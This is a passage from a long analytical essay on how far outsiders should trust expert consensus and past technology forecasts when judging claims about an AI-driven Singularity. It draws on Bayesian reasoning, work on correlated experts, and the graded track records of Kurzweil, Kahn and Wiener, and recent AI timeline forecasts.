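Readers can easily mistake the second kind of consensus for the third. Suppose nine researchers out of ten give the Singularity a 70 percent chance and the tenth gives it 20 percent. Nine would say yes if asked whether they expect it to happen. A newspaper could truthfully run the headline "90 percent of experts expect the Singularity", and many readers would take this to mean that it is 90 percent likely. But no expert in the group puts the chance above 70 percent, and their average is 65 percent.

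The headline would be the same if the nine had all said 99 percent, because a yes-or-no question doesn't record how sure anyone is. Adding more respondents doesn't help, since a thousand researchers, 900 of them at 70 percent and 100 at 20 percent, would still average 65 percent. An outsider might be justified in estimating more than 70 percent if the nine had based their estimates on separate evidence, but counting them can't show whether they did.

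AI Impacts could test for the third kind of consensus by also asking researchers for the probability that AI systems will ever design and build more capable successors without human researchers. The question would set no deadline and would not assume that science continues. AI Impacts could then publish the share of answers at 95 percent or above. Only a large share could support the claim that researchers agree the event is nearly certain.

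## When agreement among experts is good evidence

If a survey found that most AI researchers were nearly certain of the Singularity, an outsider would have to decide how much to share their confidence. By Bayes' theorem, that depends on how much more likely the researchers would be to agree if the Singularity were coming than if it weren't.

Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 75 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 1, and then learns that most researchers expect it. She thinks there was a 90 percent chance that they would expect it if it is coming, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so her odds rise to 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84 percent.

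From the same starting point, she would need a ratio above 6 to reach 95 percent and a ratio of 33 to reach 99 percent. If she keeps the 90 percent figure, the chance of researchers agreeing on a Singularity that never comes would have to be about 14 percent for her to reach 95 percent, and under 3 percent for her to reach 99 percent.

So the value of a consensus depends mostly on how easily the experts could have agreed on something false. If the climate were not warming, thermometers would show no rise, and scientists would be very unlikely to agree that it was. If that chance is 1 percent, the ratio is 90, which is enough to take the same person from 75 percent to 99.6. Researchers could much more easily agree on a Singularity that never comes, because rising test scores would look the same either way. But the 50 percent chance assigned to that is only a guess, and someone who trusts researchers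 to spot obstacles early would choose a lower figure.

### Why a thousand experts may count as five

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second expert's agreement should make an outsider more confident. Suppose a researcher has an 80 percent chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, so that acceptance is twice as likely if the claim is true. A second researcher, whom Goldman would call a "non-discriminating reflector", copies the first one's opinion 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true. Her agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.8, which leaves it at 2. If she instead checked for flaws, and agreed 90 percent of the time when the first researcher was right and 60 percent when he was wrong, the ratio would rise to 3. A researcher who got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good can therefore still add evidence by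 testing Good's argument.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the opinions of people who depend on one another can sometimes be extra evidence, and he thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. He has a point, because people choose whom to follow. If hundreds of competent engineers trust one researcher after seeing her work, their trust is some evidence that she is reliable, but it doesn't amount to hundreds of separate checks of her forecast.

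The classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group and approaches 100 percent. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

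The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people's judgements can fail the independence condition even if they never talk to one another, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, a convincing but lying witness can mislead a whole jury. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80 percent of questions, and each expert answers 70 percent of those correctly. On the other 20 percent the evidence is misleading, and each expert answers only 30 percent correctly. Overall, one expert is right 62 percent of the time. The majority of a very large group is right about 80 percent of the time, and adding more people can't improve on that, because they would share the same misleading evidence.

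Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for numerical estimates, such as the year when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one expert's estimate. For *m* independent experts it would be 1/m times as large, so the group is worth

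m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five. A million experts would still be worth only five, because m can never exceed 1/r.

Five independent experts can still be very persuasive. An expert who started at even odds and now says 70 percent must have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by about 2.3. If five experts had each seen separate evidence of that strength, their combined evidence would multiply the odds by about 69, which takes an outsider from 50 percent to nearly 99. The table extends this calculation to other correlations, assuming that the experts' errors follow a bell curve.

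| Correlation of errors | What 10 experts are worth | What 1,000 experts are worth | Outsider's credence if all 1,000 say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | above 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 84.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 74.2% |

This is the best case for turning moderate opinions into near-certainty, but it depends on a correlation that nobody has measured for forecasts of the Singularity. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' estimates with answers that later became known and found only modest dependence between the sizes of different experts' errors. He also found a few enormous errors, which make averaging less reliable. But *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that agreement among experts varies widely between fields, so a figure from one field may not fit another. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and see the same test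 scores, which is a reason to expect one of the lower rows.

The calculation also works only if the experts lean towards the claim. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave the argument for an intelligence explosion only about even odds. If an outsider starts at 50 percent and every expert says 50 percent, the outsider stays at 50 percent, even if all the experts are independent.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

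Goldman's main question was how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what third parties think of their expertise, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Outsiders usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but they can notice whether one side keeps answering objections that the other side ignores. Neither side of the debate over the intelligence explosion clearly passes this test. Defenders have a good answer to the objection that ideas get harder to find, but no equally good answer to Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies can be a sign of good coaching as well as mastery.

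Qualifications show only what the awarding body assessed. Geoffrey Hinton's Turing Award is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he can predict how governments will react to them.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, although it seems odd that someone who can't answer a question could judge an expert's answer. He explained how with the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only people who know astronomy can say whether there will be one, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check. Astronomers have passed this test so often that people can believe them without following their calculations. No one has ever correctly predicted a Singularity, so an outsider has to judge forecasters by their success in predicting smaller events, which may require different skills.

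### When knowledge is the best explanation

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus supports a claim when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the claim to be true. An outsider has to rule out the possibilities that the experts were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, because they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and believed that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

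Experts can also agree for different reasons and still be wrong, because the reasons may all be bad. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Several separate influences supported this view: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive in, and drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

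Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence, a condition Miller calls social calibration. He contrasts this with a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, where, on one account, countries agreed on a text partly because its key terms could be read in several ways. "Singularity" is at least as flexible. Surveys avoid some of this problem by defining their terms, but Miller regards agreement among people who answer a poll separately as typically accidental, because each may have understood the question differently. Researchers' dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" are several decades apart, which suggests that many of them did understand the questions differently.

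Several kinds of evidence must also seem to support the claim, and the experts must not ignore or suppress contrary evidence. Miller calls this condition "apparent consilience".

Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. He imagines studies of many kinds all finding that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The studies would look convincing until somebody discovered that tobacco companies had helped pay for all of them. A trustworthy consensus on smoking would have to include scientists without ties to the industry.

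These conditions and Goldman's test of track records help explain why agreement about global warming deserves more weight than agreement about the Singularity.

| Feature | Warming of the climate | The Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | A rise in the Earth's average surface temperature | At least four claims, from AI-assisted AI research to a break in history |
| Direct measurement | Thermometers on land and at sea, and instruments on satellites | Some measurements of faster AI research, none of an intelligence explosion |
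| Feedback on past forecasts | Decades of temperatures to compare with published projections | Results for some narrower forecasts, none for the event itself |
| Independent lines of evidence | Warmer oceans, shrinking glaciers, rising seas and the physics of greenhouse gases | Arguments that share a premise, and mixed evidence on returns to research |
| Diversity of those who agree | Scientists in many disciplines and countries, with different sources of money | Mostly people who build AI or study its risks, who disagree about an explosion |

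Whether agreement among experts is good evidence depends most on whether it rests on independent lines of evidence. A fault in the world's thermometers could produce a false record of warming, but it couldn't cause glaciers to melt. The main arguments for the Singularity share a premise, so an error in that premise could undermine all of them.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the warming has already happened. A closer match for the Singularity is a forecast of the temperature in 2100, which depends on how much carbon dioxide people decide to emit. Climate scientists agree much less on an exact figure for that year, and they give ranges for different levels of emissions. AI-assisted AI research, however, is more like observed warming, because METR and others have measured some of its effects.

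### Who counts as an expert

An expert in Goldman's strong sense has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. An expert in his weak sense only has to know the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Many people are experts on the Singularity in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that they are experts in the strong sense.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that politicians defer too readily to computer scientists and technology executives about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, people who expect AGI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about three questions:

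- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether new ideas will overcome bottlenecks faster than bottlenecks appear

Training in machine learning doesn't settle any of these questions. Hinton himself attributed the difference between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini want philosophers, political theorists and historically minded scholars of technology to take a larger part in the debate.

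They are right that building AI systems and predicting history are different skills. But they go too far in saying that the answers to their three questions can't be scientifically proved. Whether ideas outpace bottlenecks in AI research depends partly on the returns to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues have since tried to estimate. Better data may not settle the question soon, but they can make some answers much less plausible.

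No single profession covers every step from today's AI to the Singularity. Machine-learning researchers know most about what AI systems can do and what limits their training. Growth economists study whether a feedback loop would speed up or fade. Forecasters have practice turning mixed evidence into probabilities, and philosophers can find hidden premises and ambiguous terms. An expert on one step is often a novice on the next, so machine-learning researchers' survey answers about economics and politics are mostly amateur opinion.

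Experts in other professions don't settle the question either. Fisher and Severini describe some economists who expect AI to transform productivity within decades and others, such as Daron Acemoglu, who refuse to look more than ten years ahead. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data that Kurzweil used, thinks that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which level off. But sceptics who trust curves can be as wrong as enthusiasts. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, and in the United States it has reached about 92 percent, though he had said that his figure was only notional.

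Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgment is evidence only if it is significantly more likely to be true than a novice's. Machine-learning researchers easily meet that standard when they explain how a model works. Nobody has shown that they meet it when they predict events decades away, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tests of expert forecasters are a reason for caution.

### Who joins the field, and who pays

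People who think human-level AI is impossible are unlikely to spend their careers trying to build it, so some of the agreement within the field may come from who chose to join. Similarly, a poll of theologians would find widespread belief in God partly because believers are more likely to become theologians.

Fisher and Severini think this probably affected Müller and Bostrom's survey, which Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence*, though they don't measure the effect. About 68 percent of the survey's respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and ideas about the Singularity were common in those circles. If Fisher and Severini are right, the survey presented the movement's own assumptions as expert opinion. The objection is weaker for the later AI Impacts surveys, which sampled the field more widely.

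In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. The field has become more receptive since then. This shift is useful evidence if the sceptics changed their minds after seeing what large models could do, but much less useful if enthusiasts joined the field and outnumbered them. Surveying a new sample every few years can't show which happened, but surveying the same researchers again could.

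Money can bias experts even when they are sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have a similar reason to promise enormous progress, because they need investors to pay for it.

But a financial interest can bias a forecast in either direction. The investor Marc Andreessen accused some executives who warn about AI of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. He funds start-ups, so he has a reason to play down the dangers. A company that fears regulation may describe its models as ordinary software, and an academic who can't afford large experiments may prefer to believe that large models are a dead end. Outsiders therefore can't correct for these interests by subtracting a fixed amount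 from every forecast.

Readers can give extra weight to people who reach conclusions they didn't want. For example, an unfavourable result from a drug company's own study is more convincing than a favourable one.

### What deference still supports

Someone who decides to ignore experts still has to form an opinion some other way. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle the disputed question themselves, because training gives experts a significant advantage. Outsiders have biases too, and they are more likely than researchers to have learned about AI from its most quotable enthusiasts and critics.

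Someone can discount a consensus without treating it as evidence against the claim. If researchers were equally likely to agree whether or not the Singularity was coming, the likelihood ratio of their agreement would be 1, and someone who had put the probability of the Singularity at 75 percent would keep it there.

The sensible way to defer to experts is to accept the claims they agree on, with roughly the confidence they have in them. An outsider without strong contrary evidence should therefore accept that human-level AI and recursive self-improvement are possible, and give human-level AI better than even odds this century. An outsider who defers to the median researcher should also give the argument for an intelligence explosion about a 50 percent chance of being correct. Anyone who is nearly certain of an explosion disagrees with that researcher and needs some other reason for their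 confidence.

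## How past predictions of AI and other technologies fared

No forecaster has a track record on the Singularity itself, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 machines could do very little of that work. One famous failure is poor evidence that AI researchers in general can't forecast their own field, though writers often quote Simon to show this.

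### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 in *How We're Predicting AI*. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median if it came from a group. He then counted the years between when each prediction was made and the year it gave for human-level AI.

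The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested a popular joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found it wrong. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

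The conclusion about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. One column used the label "expert authority", but it described how someone had arrived at a prediction, as opposed to other methods such as a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

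AI Impacts published Armstrong's new count, which sorts the predictions by the predictor's occupation. In this count, "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on human-level AI.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
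| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This preference is strongest among people trying to build human-level AI and much weaker among other AI researchers. So experts and laymen do make different predictions. This means the 2012 paper gave no good reason to think the experts' predictions aren't more accurate, but it doesn't show that they are.

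The error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for doubting the experts, which is that people who predict human-level AI get almost no practice or feedback.

A database of public statements also overrepresents enthusiasts, because a researcher who expects AI in eighty years has little reason to announce it. In the early 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie avoided this problem by surveying 67 computer scientists. Most of them correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. In Armstrong and Sotala's database, the whole survey counts as one prediction, with the same weight as a single enthusiast's guess. The complaint that AI researchers always say "twenty years" is therefore fair to those who made headlines, but Michie's survey suggests that most of their colleagues were more cautious.

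In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known claims about AI, including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

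### Kurzweil's report cards

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost anyone else who expects the Singularity. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded all 147 of his own predictions for 2009. Hines's *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, a figure Kurzweil's admirers often repeat.

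Other people graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions much lower than the 86 percent he gave himself. *Assessing Kurzweil* used volunteers to grade his predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results from another 34 volunteers, who later graded 105 predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the list that an admirer had cited as proof of the 86 percent.

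| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Volunteers | for 2009 | about a third true, a third mixed, a third false |
| Luu | the list cited for the 86% | 7% correct |
| Volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true, 10% undecided, 67% false or weakly false |

Part of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In his review, he argued that new chips had several processor cores, so one device contained several computers and people were very close to having a dozen. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that nobody else counts computers that way. Trivial predictions also push the score up. Kurzweil's false prediction that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys was followed by a true one that local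 roads would still be mostly conventional, and both counted equally.

Kurzweil was wrong most often about virtual reality, hardware and medicine. Luu blames the errors on Kurzweil's method, which assumes that progress in almost every field is exponential or faster. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline. He did better on software. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 1998, and one did in 1997.

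Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is also 2029, and that prediction may turn out much better than the rest of the list. He has not changed it, and some forecasters in 2026 expect human-level AI sooner. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022 many careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Simon's mistake. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters predicted how well AI would do on several tests. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median specialist gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached that standard. Across four tests, the superforecasters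 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of less than 10 percent, and the specialists gave them about 25 percent.

Superforecasters earned the name by being well calibrated on questions about politics and economics, so their failure here shows that the skill doesn't automatically carry over to AI. The specialists were also wrong, but by less, so knowing the field helped on this small set of questions.

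In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research in 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress was about two-thirds as fast as they had forecast. By November 2026 they thought progress had moved ahead of their forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

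Whether the *AI 2027* scenario is early or late depends on the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted, and the gap was widening. This could be consistent with AI greatly speeding up a company's research, because AI might do so by helping with short tasks.

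Forecasters have also moved their own dates. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, with AI able to handle eight-hour programming tasks by the summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that progress had been about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. A year later, AI was speeding up progress more than he had expected. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

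Kokotajlo's group has published revisions to its forecasts as it made them. In April 2026 its milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, though they felt somewhat more confident in them.

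Then METR published its report, and all the contributors to the November update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's figures imply.

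When an event happens that a model gave a 4 percent chance, there is good reason to distrust the model, but that doesn't show that its replacement is right. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model failed. Several forecasters also changed their forecasts at the same time because of the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A median forecast that can shift by three years in three months was probably far less certain than it looked.

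Other forecasters accepted the direction of the change but not its size. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many of the others should have changed their minds months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the same acceleration. According to Mother Jones, some observers who had been more sceptical have partly changed their views. None of the new dates has arrived yet, so nobody can count these forecasts as successes.

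### Lists of inventions

Predictions about other technologies give a larger sample. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast for Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

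Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true. The successes include business computers and television broadcast straight from satellites to homes, and the worst failures include human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Their meaning isn't entirely clear, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. If so, they were far too confident. Giving every item 92.5 percent when 45 percent come true gives an average logarithmic loss of 1.46, about twice the 0.69 from giving every item 50 percent.

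The futurist Andy Hines later tried to mark the same list strictly and got similar results. Albright's judges considered about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than 50 percent in any other field. Kay (1998) had noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone who projected the progress of the early 1960s forward would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Some of the missing inventions were possible but unwanted. Kay pointed out that engineers could have built automated grocery stores, but people didn't care for them.

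Researchers and bloggers have graded several other collections of predictions, using different methods, and have rarely found more than half correct. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. The consultancy Arb Research graded several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu started from a Wikipedia list of futurists, to avoid picking only good or bad ones, and scored the few whose predictions were clear enough.

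| Predictions | Graded by | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | eight experts | about 45% |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | under half, including those still coming true |
| Asimov and Clarke | Arb Research | a little under half |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | about a third |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |

These rates aren't comparable, because a forecaster can score well by making safe predictions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for taking the other side of bad bets that people offered him. A 45 percent hit rate on bold predictions may take more skill. The table does show that very knowledgeable and confident forecasters have often been wrong about half the time or more.

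Wise found that technical experts were at best slightly more accurate than other people, and that specialists in the particular technology were no more accurate. He also found that people predict a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself. This matters for the Singularity because predictions of AI-assisted AI research and autonomous self-improvement are about what machines will do, while the prediction of a break in human history is about their effects.

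Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, they did little better than calling every outcome equally likely, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Luu came to a similar view of futurists, most of whom applied a favourite idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. The better predictors in Luu's collection knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. But Luu chose these people from memory, and may have remembered them because they were right.

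The most useful study for judging a claim that something will eventually happen is a 2013 comparison of technology forecasting methods by Fye and three colleagues. They found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Shorter-term and quantitative forecasts were more accurate, but expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that happened at all, on time or not. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

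This is the best support in the historical record for trusting researchers who say that self-improving AI is coming but disagree about the date. The support is still limited, because most of the forecasts concerned ordinary products and techniques, which resemble earlier inventions far more than an intelligence explosion does. A method can also be better than others at predicting whether something will happen and still be wrong quite often.

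### Atoms, aircraft, fusion and population

People who argue about the Singularity tend to prefer anecdotes about individual predictions to hit rates. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* warned that anyone who picks past predictions unsystematically will end up with the people who were right and those who were spectacularly wrong. Anecdotes can still show how a forecast goes wrong, but they shouldn't be treated as a fair sample.

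In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but no one had yet thought of using a chain reaction.

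Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two made their first powered flight in December 1903. About ten weeks before that flight, the *New York Times* had suggested that developing a flying machine might take one million to ten million years of work.

Fusion power has taken longer than predicted. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel until December 2022, and building a power station is much harder.

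Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind but very bad at predicting insight. Rutherford's prediction fits this well, since what was missing was an insight. Fusion fits less well, because physicists in 1955 already knew that it powers the sun and still misjudged the grind by decades. Many forecasts of human-level AI assume it will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, but Armstrong and Sotala point out that the forecasters seldom show that no new insight is needed.

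The closest of these cases to an intelligence explosion is about people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population can master its environment better and grow faster. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

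where N is the population and t the year. It goes to infinity late in 2026, and they gave the date as Friday 13 November. This is the same kind of growth as in Bostrom's hyperbolic example. Each doubling of the population roughly doubles its growth rate, a much stronger feedback than anyone needs to assume for AI. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent, and the team put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way.

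| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too cautious, because world population was ahead of it. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. It fell behind the curve around 2000. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, when the population was still above the curve, so being ahead of schedule did not show that the loop would last.

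According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't believe that the population would become infinite. He used the equation to draw attention to population growth. The episode is still a fair test of the method, and Thorstad cites it as a warning against projecting accelerating growth into the future. The data also didn't determine the date very precisely, since *End of the world in 2026?* finds that an adjusted version of the equation, with its doomsday around 2100, fits reasonably well too.

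Alexander (2019) accepts in *1960* that the curve failed but draws a different lesson. More people invented more technology, and better technology fed more people. The second half of that loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth slowed even though people kept inventing. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop, because companies could then turn money into researchers without waiting for the population to grow. If that is right, the population curve failed for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. But its failure still shows that a feedback loop can last for centuries and then stop within a generation, for reasons its equation leaves out. AI's loop could also fail, for example if chips run short or investors stop paying for them.

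### Which past cases resemble self-improving AI

Anyone who wants to turn these cases into a probability has to choose a reference class. One simple way to get from a record to an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s out of n similar cases, and one knows nothing else, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Human-level AI might belong in the class of machines that do something nature already does. Birds fly, the sun runs on fusion, radioactive rocks release nuclear energy and brains think. Engineers have reproduced the first three, and three successes out of three give an estimated 80 percent chance of success for the fourth. The record falls to two out of three if fusion must supply electricity to ordinary customers to qualify. An intelligence explosion might instead belong with growth that feeds on itself and heads for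 infinity. The only example in that class is the population curve, which failed to continue that way.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that do what nature does | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same, with fusion counted as not yet achieved | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Growth that feeds on itself and heads for infinity | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication | about 80% correct | about 80% |
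| Their forecasts in any other field | 50% correct or less | 50% or less |

These estimates are not serious forecasts. The first three rows have tiny samples, and flight is a familiar example because it succeeded. The last two rows use a 33-year deadline, so a claim that something will happen eventually should do better than they suggest, since some of the items marked "Not Yet" will come true. The estimate ranges from 33 to 80 percent depending only on which cases count as similar.

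Some of the disagreement disappears when each claim is compared with its own class of past predictions. The claim that AI will assist AI research is a forecast about computing, where the record is good. The claim that AI will improve itself autonomously resembles both a computing forecast and a forecast that a machine will do something nature already does, because people already design machines. An intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps feeding on itself. A break in human history is a prediction about effects, which Wise found to be the harder kind. An optimist who cites aircraft and a sceptic who cites population may therefore both be using sensible comparisons, but for different claims.

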